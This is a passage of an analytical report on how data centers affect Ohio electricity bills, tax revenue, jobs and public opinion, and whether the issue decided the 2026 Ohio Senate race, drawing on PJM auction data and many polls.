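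What a customer owes depends on how much power the customer uses at the peak. PJM's measure is an average over five peak hours in the summer, as ACEEE, an energy-efficiency research group, explains. For standard residential customers of FirstEnergy, which serves much of northern Ohio, the average share is between about 2.5 and 3.2 kilowatts. A household with a share of 3 kilowatts, or 0.003 megawatts, would pay these amounts in a 30-day month:

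- Before the price rise: $28.92 × 0.003 × 30 = $2.60

- At the price in force during the Senate campaign: $329.17 × 0.003 × 30 = $29.63

The increase is about $27 a month, or $329 a year. The same calculation for each year gives the following charges:

| Year of service | Price per megawatt-day | Monthly charge for a 3-kilowatt household |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024–May 2025 | $28.92 | $2.60 |
| June 2025–May 2026 | $269.92 | $24.29 |
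| June 2026–May 2027 | $329.17 | $29.63 |
| June 2027–May 2028 | $333.44 | $30.01 |
| June 2028–May 2029 | $325.00 | $29.25 |

Actual bills will differ somewhat. PJM (2026) points out that some suppliers own power plants or have separate contracts with them, so they don't pay the auction price for everything. Households in Duke Energy's territory in southwestern Ohio also started from a higher price, $96.24, according to PJM's *2022 Ohio State Infrastructure Report* (2023), so their increase would be about $21 a month. But the calculation is consistent with what FirstEnergy told federal regulators, that the first jump in price would raise its customers' bills by 11% to 20%. In the example, that jump adds almost $22 a month, or 14% of a $150 bill.

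### How much of the increase comes from data centers

Joseph Bowring, president of PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for an estimated $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July 2026 auction, or 38%. Over the four auctions since prices jumped, he put their share at 46%, or $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion.

By Election Day, Ohioans had started paying for only two of those four auctions. Data centers were responsible for about $16.6 billion of the $30.8 billion cost of those two, or 54%, based on the monitor's totals. The example household would have paid about $450 in capacity charges between June 2025 and the election, and at that share data centers would account for roughly $240 of it. At the current capacity price, data centers add about $195 a year to the household's bill.

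Most of this cost comes from data centers that do not exist yet. The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the December 2025 auction's cost to data centers, and Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of that was for centers not yet built. PJM has to buy capacity ahead of time, so households pay for forecast demand. If a developer cancels a project, households don't get their money back.

The forecasts may well have been too high. PJM had planned a special purchase of 6,800 megawatts to fill a shortage of generating capacity. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*, reported that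 later in November, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor urged PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centers out of the forecast. They warned that holding the auction as planned could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

The industry can fairly answer that slow growth in supply also raised prices. A nine-fold rise in price should have attracted new power plants, but the July auction brought in only about 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades, against a shortage of 6,831 megawatts. Lahvis and colleagues blame slow permits, scarce equipment and uncertainty about future market rules. If builders could have added plants quickly, the same data centers would have raised prices much less. The monitor's 54% is therefore the amount households would have saved without data centers, given how slowly supply was growing, and not data centers' exact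 share of the blame. Lahvis and colleagues still call data centers "the primary driver" of the risk that the region will run short of power.

Capacity is also only one part of a power bill. It made up about 16% of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025, up from 6.5% the year before, according to Utility Dive. In August, Howland (2026) reported in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* that the monitor put data center load at 9% of all wholesale costs so far in 2026. Bowring says data centers have raised energy and transmission prices too, so $195 a year probably underestimates their full effect on a household.

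### Did bills rise by thousands of dollars?

In ads quoted by MPR News, Brown's supporters accused Husted of "causing electric bills to spike by thousands of dollars." Brown told Signal Ohio that Husted had forced Ohioans "to pay thousands more." Neither statement includes a time period, and the claim depends heavily on one.

The claim is false as a statement about a single year. The average Ohio household's annual electricity cost rose by $702 between 2019 and June 2026, according to figures in Abernethy's fact-check. That increase has several causes, including the price of natural gas. Data centers' share of the capacity charge would account for a little more than a quarter of the increase.

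The claim is easier to defend as a running total. If the increase built up evenly over those seven years, a household would have paid about $2,450 more than if its bill had stayed at the 2019 level. That is "thousands," but it includes general inflation and all other causes of higher electricity prices. At $195 a year, the amount data centers add through the capacity charge would take more than ten years to reach $2,000.

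Some estimates of data centers' effect are much higher. *Ohioans are Bankrolling Data Centers and Facing Skyrocketing Electric Bills* (Goodnight, 2026), written for the progressive advocacy group Innovation Ohio, put the additional cost at about $70 a month for the average family. That figure is a prediction of future charges, including the cost of new power lines. At that rate, the total would pass $2,000 in two and a half years. But $70 a month is $840 a year, which is more than the whole increase since 2019, so the estimate can't describe what Ohioans had paid by the time they voted.

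Brown's supporters were right that data centers had made electricity more expensive, but they greatly exaggerated the increase. A more accurate figure for the ad would have been a few hundred dollars, which is still a lot for a family on a tight budget to pay toward buildings that may never open.

### Power lines and AEP Ohio's terms

Data centers can also raise bills by requiring new transmission lines. Transmission made up 22% of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025, more than capacity did. It explains less of the recent jump, because transmission costs grew by 4.5% that year while capacity costs grew by 262%. But customers pay for a power line over decades, and PJM's planned transmission projects for Ohio rose from $762 million in 2022 to about $2.8 billion in 2024, according to its *2024 Ohio State Infrastructure Report* (2025). Utilities also build lines to replace old equipment, so only part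 of the increase is due to data centers.

AEP Ohio requires large new data centers to make minimum payments, which address the risk that the utility will build too much. That risk is considerable because nobody knows how much power the centers will need. Signal Ohio reported that AEP projected demand of 5 gigawatts by 2030, while a report for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce projected 7.6. If the utility builds for the higher projection and demand reaches only the lower one, the companies that signed contracts will have to cover most of the difference.

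The terms leave households exposed in other ways. They don't apply to data centers that were already running, or to customers of Ohio's other utilities. A power line may last much longer than the 12 years a company has to pay. And because PJM sets the capacity price for the whole region, a data center in Virginia can raise it for a family in Columbus, whatever Ohio's regulators decide. The terms might help a little indirectly, because a developer that has to pay for unused capacity has a reason to reserve less, which should lower demand forecasts.

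PJM's special purchase of capacity raised the same problem again. In its August proposal, PJM said that protecting households from the cost would depend on the states (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Ohio wasn't ready to provide that protection. In June, Ohio House Democrats (2026) had warned Governor DeWine that everyone in the state would pay unless regulators created a separate class of rates for large data centers, and had asked him to act because the legislature had no more sessions scheduled before the fall. Federal regulators later approved only part of PJM's plan, largely because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

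Bowring wants PJM to keep data centers out of the regular auction. They would contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. He told Utility Dive that without a separate auction, the companies cannot keep the promise they made at the White House to protect other customers from higher prices.

### When a large customer lowers rates

Data centers can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Many of a utility's costs, such as poles, wires and substations, stay the same however much power it delivers, so a new customer who helps cover them leaves less for the others to pay. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, found in 2025 that average prices had tended to rise less in states where electricity use was growing.

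Large customers lower rates when serving them costs less per megawatt than the utility already spends on average, or when they pay the additional cost themselves. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $600 million a year and peak demand of 6,000 megawatts, so it has to collect $100,000 per megawatt each year. If data centers add 1,000 megawatts and the existing grid can handle them, the charge falls to about $86,000. If the utility has to spend another $150 million a year on equipment to serve them and spreads that over all its customers, the charge rises to about $107,000. The charge would stay at $100,000 if the added spending were $100 million a year.

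Power lines in central Ohio could meet that condition, since AEP's terms guarantee years of payments from new data centers. A data center also runs day and night, so it uses the lines more fully than a household does. But generating capacity in PJM is scarce, so another megawatt of demand raises the price of every existing megawatt. A household could pay slightly less for delivery because of data centers and still pay more overall. This should change if enough new plants open, but PJM has already bought capacity through May 2029 at close to the current price.

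### The sales-tax exemption

The exemption from Ohio's 5.75% sales tax saves a company $57.5 million on every $1 billion of equipment it buys. A project generally qualifies if it costs at least $100 million, and the exemption can last up to 15 years, according to CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected*. Companies replace their servers every few years, so they can use the exemption repeatedly in the same building. The exemption also covers gas plants that data centers own, Signal Akron reported. A company that builds its own gas plant to avoid raising its neighbors' electric bills can therefore reduce the state's tax revenue further.

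The three largest users, Amazon, Meta and Google, can extend their exemptions to 40 years if they invest $8 billion in Ohio, according to an article on the Ohio House of Representatives website. They must also maintain a minimum payroll in the state. Amazon's minimum is $1.5 million a year, enough to pay 15 people $100,000 each.

Ohio gave up $1.57 billion in sales tax in 2025, more than eleven times its forecast and almost three times the $555 million it lost in 2024. At a rate of 5.75%, that is equivalent to about $27 billion of tax-free purchases. Counties and other local bodies that collect sales tax lost another $167 million in 2024 and $446 million in 2025, according to CBS News and Signal Akron.

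The "over $2.5 billion" in the pro-Brown ads most likely comes from the Chamber of Commerce's 2025 report by Saurav Roychoudhury, a finance professor at Capital University. He counted $2.5 billion in state and local tax breaks between 2017 and 2024, including the sales-tax exemption, state job-creation credits, and local property-tax reductions. Because the Chamber supports the industry, Husted would have trouble dismissing the number as a Democratic invention. The ads' figure could also be based on the $2.7 billion that state and local governments lost in sales tax alone in 2024 and 2025.

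If anything, the ads understated the cost. The Chamber's total stops before 2025, by far the most expensive year, and adding that year's lost sales tax would raise it to about $4.5 billion. State officials had also underestimated their own commitments. Signal Ohio reported that in May 2026 they listed $2.3 billion in exemptions for 18 companies, some lasting until 2058, and warned that the final cost could be "significantly higher." Ohio had already given up $2.1 billion in state sales tax over the previous two years.

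Supporters of the exemption say Ohio would never have collected much of this money, because without the exemption the companies would have built elsewhere, though both sides of the debate are guessing about what the companies would do. Roychoudhury estimated that ending the exemption would reduce the state's total tax collections by $500 million over five years. But he made that estimate before Ohio disclosed how much the exemption was costing, and the higher the cost, the more investment would have to leave for repeal to lose money. Baram reported that House Speaker Matt Huffman told the Ohio Capital Journal that many of the companies "are already coming here to build these data centers anyway."

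Competition between states makes it harder for Ohio to find out what would happen without its subsidies. CBPP, a left-leaning research group that wants states to end subsidies for data centers, counts 40 states that offer them in some form. Its report *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026) lists Illinois among the states that paused theirs in 2026. Going without subsidies becomes less risky for Ohio as more states pause theirs.

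DeWine announced his pause on new exemptions on May 27, 2026. His spokesman said the governor wanted to wait while a legislative committee studied data centers, and his office cited the growing use of the tax break. *Ohio calls time on data-center tax break after cost balloons* (Levy, 2026) reports that DeWine still supported the industry and said its roughly $37 billion of investment in 2024 and 2025 had been worthwhile. Business groups and unions warned that projects would go to other states.

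The pause did not affect the agreements Ohio had already signed. Amazon, Meta and Google can continue buying equipment tax-free, possibly for decades, so the annual cost could keep rising even if the state never approves another exemption. Zach Schiller, an economist at the progressive think tank Policy Matters Ohio, doubted whether the state could legally get out of its contracts.

### Jobs, local taxes and water

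The industry's employment claims are strongest for construction. Roychoudhury counted 19,400 temporary jobs building Ohio data centers in 2024 and 17,300 permanent jobs operating them. Totals that include suppliers and other businesses are much larger, such as the 100,000 jobs cited by Bloomberg Government, but many of those jobs are nowhere near a data center.

The figure for permanent jobs is surprisingly high, at about 97 for each of the 179 facilities in the Chamber's report. Companies promised far fewer in their agreements with the state. Amazon pledged 1,058 jobs, but the other facilities pledged an average of about 30 each. These pledges are minimums, and companies may hire more. But a township should probably plan on something closer to 30 jobs, since the company has committed to nothing more.

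The jobs look expensive even by the industry's own count. Ohio gave up $1.57 billion in state sales tax in 2025, or about $91,000 for each of the 17,300 permanent jobs. Including construction workers lowers that to about $43,000. The cost per job may be lower still, because the job figures are a year older than the tax figure and employment has probably grown. Roychoudhury estimated that data centers also generated $5.2 billion in taxes between 2017 and 2024, about twice what they received in tax breaks.

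Local governments can gain revenue from a data center even though they usually waive 75% of its property tax for 15 to 30 years. A building that would otherwise owe $4 million a year pays $1 million, which may be far more than the farmland it replaced generated. But homeowners whose own property taxes have risen sharply may resent the discount, and people who live near a data center don't always decide how it is taxed. In Jerome Township, northwest of Columbus, county officials approved ten-year tax abatements for two Amazon data centers. Residents complained about an "industrial buzz," and township trustees imposed a nine-month moratorium on new data centers, Baram reported.

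Water is more a regional problem than a statewide one. Signal Ohio's account of the Chamber report cites a state study that projects 56 separate water shortfalls in central Ohio by 2040 under the most likely scenario. The state would need to spend between $350 million and $455 million on water infrastructure over 15 years. Data centers are only one source of the growth in demand, and cooling systems that reuse water need much less. A resident therefore needs to know how much water a particular project will draw on the hottest days, where the water will come from, and who will pay for the pipes.

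### What information could fix, and what it could not

Companies could correct several misunderstandings by publishing facts. One is the belief that data centers have added thousands of dollars a year to a customer's electric bill. Companies could also tell more people in Columbus about the minimum payments AEP requires of data centers. A developer whose cooling system recirculates its water can publish its daily water use and let the local utility confirm the figures.

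Better information about jobs or the sales-tax exemption would help the industry less. The construction work is real and should count in the industry's favor, but a resident who learns that a typical facility has promised 30 permanent jobs may become more opposed to it. Opposition to the tax exemption grew after Ohio disclosed its actual cost, and DeWine's pause followed.

Fixing the capacity charge requires changing who pays it. PJM could hold Bowring's separate auction, and Ohio could create a statewide rate class that makes large data centers cover any special purchases made for them. Husted's bill would not have removed data centers from the regular auction. Without these changes, Ohio households will keep paying part of the cost.

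Only the legislature can permanently end or reduce the exemption, and existing contracts may protect the largest companies even if it does. Companies could voluntarily give up some of the benefit or pay more to nearby communities. But publicity and money might not satisfy the Jerome Township residents who can hear the servers and want quiet.

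## Could better explanation have changed public opinion?

Public opinion had already shifted considerably against data centers when the NRSC asked AI companies to change it. In August 2025, about 43% of registered voters surveyed by Heatmap Pro, a research service from Heatmap News, said they would support a new data center near where they lived, and 42% said they would oppose one. Heatmap Pro repeated the question, and opposition reached 51% by February 2026. In its August 8–13 survey of 2,045 voters, just before the memo, three-quarters opposed a nearby data center, most of them strongly, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The committee had some reason to write that Americans were still making up their minds, because opinion was changing, but it was turning against data centers while companies were already holding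 open houses and offering local grants.

### The main national polls

Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,000 adults by telephone on March 2–18 and asked, for the first time, whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence." Seventy-one percent were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 27% were in favor. Only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, and opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

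The share of adult citizens who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Support fell from 21% to 14%. The center, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,320 people between June 16 and July 19 for the later poll.

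Gallup found 71% opposition and Annenberg found 49% in nearly the same weeks. The most likely reason for the gap is that Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, while Gallup recorded no opinion only when people volunteered it. Many of the opponents Gallup counted may therefore have had only mild objections, and a good explanation would have the best chance of persuading them. Strong opponents are harder to persuade, and they made up 48% of respondents in Gallup's March survey and 44% in Annenberg's summer survey.

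Ipsos surveyed 4,531 people for Reuters in early June. According to BOE Report (2026), 57% would oppose a data center in their community, and 64% disagreed that building data centers "at a rapid pace" was mainly a good thing, though people in that group could still accept slower construction. The poll's best-known figure, that 77% worried about data centers raising electricity costs, doesn't measure opposition, because someone can worry about their bill and still want the jobs.

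### How the question changes the answer

People object more to data centers when asked about ones closer to home. In July, America Is All In (2026), a climate coalition, found that Americans supported building data centers in the US by 43% to 34% but opposed them in their own community by 44% to 35%. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 2,702 registered voters in April, and Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) cites a Stockton University poll in New Jersey that also found one.

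Bowling Green State University, in northwestern Ohio, asked Ohioans three versions of the question. *Survey of 1000 Ohio Registered Voters, April 2026 Toplines* (Alexander, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers from April 7–14, before Brown's ads. *BGSU Poll* (Bowling Green State University, 2026) reports the answers from 1,000 likely voters on September 1–10. The table shows the share opposed in each poll.

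| Poll | In the US | In the state | In the local area | Near home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America Is All In, July | 34% | – | 44% | – |
| Change Research, April | 53% | – | 65% | 73–74% |
| Stockton, New Jersey voters | 40% | 52% | 65% | – |
| Alexander and colleagues, Ohio, April | 42% | 47% | 62% | – |
| Bowling Green State University, Ohio, September | 55% | 63% | 75% | – |

In both months, Ohioans' answers about data centers nationally and locally differed by about 20 points. Some Ohioans evidently wanted data centers built, but somewhere else. A company can't win those people over by explaining why the country needs data centers, because they already accept that.

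Mentioning AI in a survey question can also increase opposition. In October 2025, Ohio Northern University (2025) asked half of a sample of 1,638 Ohio adults about "data centers" and the other half about "AI centers." Ohioans favored data centers by 36% to 26% but opposed AI centers by 37% to 31%. The effect was much smaller in Change Research's national test in April 2026, where opposition was 55% when the description mentioned AI and 51% when it didn't. Change Research only listed AI as one use of the building, which is a weaker cue than calling the building an "AI center." But by then many people probably also connected data centers with AI without a reminder.

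Support rises when the company covers its own costs, but how much again depends on the question. In Tony Fabrizio's poll, 61% favored allowing construction with unspecified conditions. When Third Way specified that data centers would use no water and pass no electricity costs to ratepayers, 43% supported building them in their state and 41% opposed it (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026, *What's in It for Me?*). Fabrizio also asked only whether respondents would allow a data center, not whether they supported one. Most voters may tolerate a data center that covers its own costs, but far fewer seem to want one.

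### What changed in Ohio

Less than a year before the memo, Ohioans leaned in favor of data centers when the pollster left out the word "AI". By September 2026, 63% opposed building them in the state. In the five months between Bowling Green's two surveys, opposition to a local data center rose by 13 points, and support for a temporary ban rose from 71% to 78%.

Brown's ads ran during the last two of those months, but they can't explain the whole change. Annenberg found a 12-point rise nationwide over a shorter period, mostly before the ads began. A little of the change could also come from Bowling Green surveying registered voters in April and likely voters in September.

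Many Ohioans blamed data centers for their bills long before Brown's first ad. EMC Research's *Ohio Voter Survey Results* (2026), which the Ohio Environmental Council published, reports that in February 82% of 1,343 likely voters believed data centers were "driving up the costs of energy for everyday households." EMC had asked them to accept or reject that claim. When Bowling Green asked more neutrally in April whether data centers were good or bad for home energy costs, 60% said mostly bad, and the share rose to 69% by September.

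In April, Ohioans were much less certain about the benefits. On local jobs, 34% expected a mostly good effect, 24% a mostly bad one, and 42% neither. The answers on local tax revenue were similar. Only 26% had heard a lot about data centers. If explanation could have changed minds, the companies' best chance was to talk about jobs and tax revenue, and to start in spring rather than late August.

### What people object to

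The reasons people give depend on how pollsters ask. When pollsters list possible harms, people tend to express concern about nearly all of them. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), from the AI policy group ARI, asked 2,202 registered voters in July about six worries. The most common, including higher bills and deals made without public input, each concerned 77%, while the least common, industrial noise, concerned 73%.

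In an April web survey described in Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, half of opponents, answering in their own words, mentioned the resources that data centers consume, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic or the loss of land, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, including utility bills. Most of the rest objected to AI. Among supporters, 55% named jobs.

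OpenAI paid for a late October survey in which TrueDot.ai polled 1,952 registered voters. Lundry reports that when voters had to choose one worry, the most common choice was higher electricity bills, at 23%, followed by harms from AI and strain on the grid, at 15% each, and water use, at 13%.

Yet the worry people name most often may not be what separates supporters from opponents. Researchers at Harvard and MIT surveyed 1,000 people in November 2025, when 40% still supported a data center in their area and 32% opposed one. About two-thirds expected electricity prices to rise, but concern about the community's quality of life was twice as important in explaining support, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). A worry that most people share does little to explain why some accept a project and others oppose it. Gallup found a similar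 pattern. Opposition was 78% among people worried about the environment and 52% among those who weren't. The gap was smaller for worry about the supply and cost of energy, at 73% to 65%.

A campaign that addressed only electricity bills could leave other objections unanswered. A company that proved it paid for every power line it needed would remove the most common complaint, but it could still face neighbors who wanted the fields left as they were. In an August survey for *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), ITIF, a think tank that favors building data centers, asked 2,007 adults about nearby land with no other viable use. They preferred leaving it empty to putting a data center on it by 49% to 33%.

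### Fear of AI and distrust of its makers

ITIF also found that support depends on a data center's purpose. Americans supported building more of them for online banking, video streaming and photo storage by 42% to 24%, but split 31% to 33% on data centers for training AI models. A randomized experiment at the University of Virginia compared data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. The university's National Security Institute concluded in its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities but judge the whole AI industry when they consider a data center.

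Annenberg's results complicate that conclusion. Opposition to local data centers jumped while expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed, with 42% expecting a negative effect in the spring and 39% in the summer. Heavy AI users were more hopeful about the technology, but 60% of them opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of people who never used AI. Fear of AI may help explain why data centers are less popular than warehouses, but it may not explain why their popularity fell so much in 2026.

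Distrust of the companies is a separate and more serious problem for the memo's remedy, because it affects whether people believe the explanation. Blue Rose Research and Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trusted technology companies "a lot or some" to develop AI responsibly. Sagatelova and Becker thought this distrust, which extends to government and large corporations generally, mattered more than feelings about AI.

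Annenberg found that 69% of Democrats opposed a local data center, compared with 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents. The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a June survey of more than 3,200 adults by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, found that opponents in both parties most often used the words "water" and "power" to explain why.

There is less evidence on how people's actual distance from a data center affects their views, because most pollsters ask about a hypothetical one. But a poll of Virginia, the state with the most data centers, suggests that hostility had spread well beyond the people who live near them. In 2023, 69% of voters there were comfortable with a new data center in their community. By 2026 opinion had turned against them throughout the state, including in regions far from the main cluster outside Washington, The Spokesman-Review reported.

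### Testing the explanation

The results most favorable to the committee's remedy come from *Data Centers* (2026), a message test of 1,010 registered voters that the Rainey Center, a policy group, ran on May 15–18. At the start, 29% of the voters viewed data centers favorably and 48% unfavorably. The center then told them that many facilities fill their cooling systems once and reuse the water for up to ten years. Of those voters, 37% said it made them more supportive and 6% less supportive, a net gain of 31 points. Eight other arguments produced net gains of 24 to 37 points. The center concluded that opposition "crumbles when voters get the facts."

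That conclusion is too strong. A net gain of 31 doesn't mean support rose by 31 points, because someone who already liked data centers could answer "more supportive" too. The center doesn't mention a control group, and it relied on people to judge how much a statement had changed their views.

People are poor judges of what influences their opinions, as TrueDot showed with a different question. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then asked only those who said yes how much. Only 33% of that half reported any influence. Wording the question as if an influence existed apparently led many more people to report one.

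The Rainey Center's own findings also show that voters can agree with an argument in a survey even if it matters little to them. The argument that China would win the AI race scored +30, but the same voters ranked beating China last among seven priorities for data centers. By 48% to 28%, they preferred to put local concerns about electricity and water first, even if companies then built more data centers overseas.

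The highest-scoring argument, that new data centers "bring their own power instead of drawing from the grid," also has a factual problem. The data center in Piketon may do this, but ordinary ones around Columbus don't. A company that made this claim in Ohio would have given Brown material for another ad.

*AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a randomized test that Caltech researchers ran with 2,247 registered voters in December 2025. The researchers told everyone how much water and electricity a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used in a month. One-third also learned that the water, 11.5 million gallons, would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month. Another third learned that the electricity could run 100,000 homes or a new aluminum smelter. The comparisons made little difference, and more than 60% opposed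 a local data center whichever version they saw.

This result counts against the idea that people object because they lack a sense of scale. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a full company campaign, since nobody in the experiment heard about jobs, taxes or who would pay. A comparison with 100,000 homes might alarm people as easily as reassure them.

Third Way came closest to testing the committee's idea of having the industry make its own case. On June 2, it showed 100 swing voters a clip of the investor Kevin O'Leary promising 2,000 permanent jobs from a Utah project, while the commentator Tucker Carlson questioned whether they were worth it. Most sided with Carlson, including liberals who rarely agreed with him. They also watched Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tell Congress about the benefits of AI. Most found him unpersuasive, and one said he was "selling his own medicine." A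 focus group of 100 can't represent the country, and O'Leary had to argue against a skilled opponent, though any company advertising in Ohio would have faced opponents too.

Polls from before and after the industry's real campaigns are harder to interpret. Opposition kept rising after technology companies signed the ratepayer protection pledge in March, but in May only 9% of voters told the Rainey Center that they had heard of it. A pledge so few people noticed could hardly have changed national opinion, and its failure doesn't prove that a better-known one would also have failed. Opposition might also have risen more without the companies' efforts.

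There is little experimental evidence on whether a truthful company campaign would work. A good test would randomly assign Ohio voters to see either a company's ad or an unrelated one, then ask both groups the same question about a local data center. Some voters should also see one of Brown's ads, because they would hear both sides in a real campaign. Researchers would need to ask again weeks later to see whether any change lasted. They should ask about the Senate race too, since people could come to view data centers more favorably without returning to Husted. They should also test changing the company's offer separately from describing the existing offer better.

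### Offering different terms

Published polls suggest that a better offer can change opinion substantially. In January, the Democratic pollster David Shor found that voters opposed AI data centers in their community by 44% to 31%. When he asked about data centers that would cut property taxes by 10%, they favored them by 59% to 18%, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Support for Data Centers in Shor Supply* (2026). Shor's question presented the tax cut as guaranteed, but an Ohio town that has waived most of a data center's property tax would have trouble guaranteeing one.

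Rules can also make a data center more acceptable. In June, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters about a local data center. With no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to keep it out and 21% would allow it. With safety guardrails attached, 47% would allow it and 38% would not (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, 2026). But a developer cannot offer such rules alone, because they concern what AI companies do with the technology.

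The power source also matters. Blue Rose Research, working for Climate Power, found that Americans supported a nearby data center running mainly on wind or solar by 53% to 28%, and opposed one running on coal or gas by 47% to 31%. Conservatives narrowly supported a data center running on coal or gas, by 42% to 36%. Still, a company that builds its own gas plant to avoid raising its neighbors' bills may lose some of the goodwill it hoped to gain.

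A University of Virginia survey asked 2,642 respondents who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, though 22% would accept only a payment above $1 million. Paying $10,000 to each of Pike County's roughly 27,000 residents would cost about $270 million, less than 1% of the $37 billion planned for the Piketon project's power plant and transmission lines. Large payments therefore look affordable for the biggest projects, but many opponents would still want more. People may also accept a different amount from a real developer than they name in a survey.

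The Rainey Center found that 61% of voters wanted Congress to make the ratepayer pledge binding, while only 15% thought a voluntary promise was enough. Nearly half (48%) thought the community should have the main say over a data center through a public vote. A vote would not necessarily make them more willing to accept a data center. When 47 local measures on data centers reached the ballot in November, voters chose the more restrictive side in 46.

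## Did data centers cost Husted the seat?

Brown beat Husted by 250,273 votes, 50.2% to 44.9%. Secretary of State Frank LaRose certified Ohio's results on December 4, according to The VW Independent's *Election results officially certified by Secretary of State* (2026). When CNN projected Brown as the winner on election night, he led by only 48.5% to 46.6% with 88% of the vote counted, Stevenson reported, so articles written that evening describe a two-point race. Counties are still auditing their ballots, and a recount in Lucas County added more than 2,500 missing votes, which changed the winner of a state House race. An error of that size would be about 1% of Brown's margin.

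Husted would have won without the data center issue only if it led at least 125,137 people, or about one voter in 37, to choose Brown over him. If it instead mainly led Republicans to stay home, it must have kept twice as many away, since each one who stays home loses Husted a vote without giving Brown one.

Data centers probably moved some votes, but they are much less likely to have changed the result. Republicans lost every statewide race in Ohio except auditor, including races that had little to do with data centers, such as treasurer.

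### The polls and the "dead heat"

Fox News polled 1,008 registered voters in Ohio on August 6–10, a week before the NRSC sent its memo. Brown led by 53% to 45%. Inflation was the top issue, and Fox published no figure on data centers. The poll's margin of error was about 3 points for each candidate's share but nearly 6 points for the gap between them, so Brown's true lead could have been anything from about 2 to 14 points. That range includes his final margin of 5.3 points and narrowly excludes the committee's "dead heat."

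That doesn't prove the committee was wrong in August, because the race could have moved toward Brown over the next eleven weeks. Other pollsters also found a close race at times. Quantus Insights, a Republican firm, had the candidates tied in late September, and Rasmussen Reports had Husted ahead by 2 points in mid-October. The averages of the final polls put Brown ahead by 2 or 3 points, so most pollsters underestimated him. The committee's estimate was optimistic but not absurd. Even a poll that overstated Husted's support could have correctly identified which attacks hurt him most.

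At least seven pollsters surveyed the race both before and after Brown's first data center ad in early July, which makes it possible to look for an effect.

| Pollster | Last poll before the ads | First poll after they began | Final poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Brown +8 (May 28–June 1) | Brown +8 (August 6–10) | Brown +7 (October 15–19) |
| Tulchin Research, a Democratic firm | Brown +4 (June 2–4) | Brown +4 (July 29–August 4) | None |
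| New York Times/Siena | Husted +3 (June 15–28) | Brown +3 (September 22–October 1) | Brown +5 (October 26–November 1) |
| Bowling Green State University | Husted +3 (April 7–14) | Brown +3 (September 1–10) | Brown +6 (September 29–October 9) |
| Echelon Insights, a Republican firm | Husted +6 (April 3–9) | Tied (October 16–23) | None |
| Quantus Insights | Husted +2 (March 13–14) | Tied (September 21–23) | None |
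| Emerson College | Husted +3 (December 6–8, 2025) | Husted +2 (October 31–November 1) | None |

Fox and Tulchin polled about a month into the ads, when almost all the television advertising on the subject was Brown's, and neither found any change. The other five pollsters found shifts of 1 to 6 points toward Brown, but over periods of three to eleven months in which much else happened. The Times also interviewed only about 600 people each time, so its shift could be partly chance. These polls rule out a sudden collapse in Husted's support after the ads began, but not a loss of 2 or 3 points, which would have helped Brown in a close race.

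The ads could also have helped Brown without increasing his lead. Outside groups spent more than $200 million in support of Husted and about $97 million in support of Brown. If Husted's advantage in outside spending would otherwise have narrowed Brown's lead, data centers may be part of the reason it held steady.

### The case that data centers decided it

One argument for the memo's view is that data centers quickly became a major issue in the race. They "barely registered with candidates last year," according to the summary of Gearino (2026), *'Pitchfork Populism' Over Data Centers Rattles Ohio's U.S. Senate Race*, but were prominent by October. After the vote, Zuckerman and Tobias (2026) wrote in *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio's 2026 U.S. Senate election* that affordability and data center expansion "played heavily" in the campaign. Brown chose to campaign on data centers and kept raising the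 issue until the end of the race, which he won.

Ohioans also seem to have cared more about data centers than people in similar states. Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned polling project, surveyed Ohio on August 18–29, starting on the day the NRSC sent its memo. *All Eyes on Corruption in the Buckeye State* (Smedley and Tang, 2026) reports that data centers and rising utility rates ranked higher as concerns there than in Alaska, Iowa and Texas, the other states Navigator polled. If data centers decided a Senate race in any of these four states, Ohio's is a good candidate.

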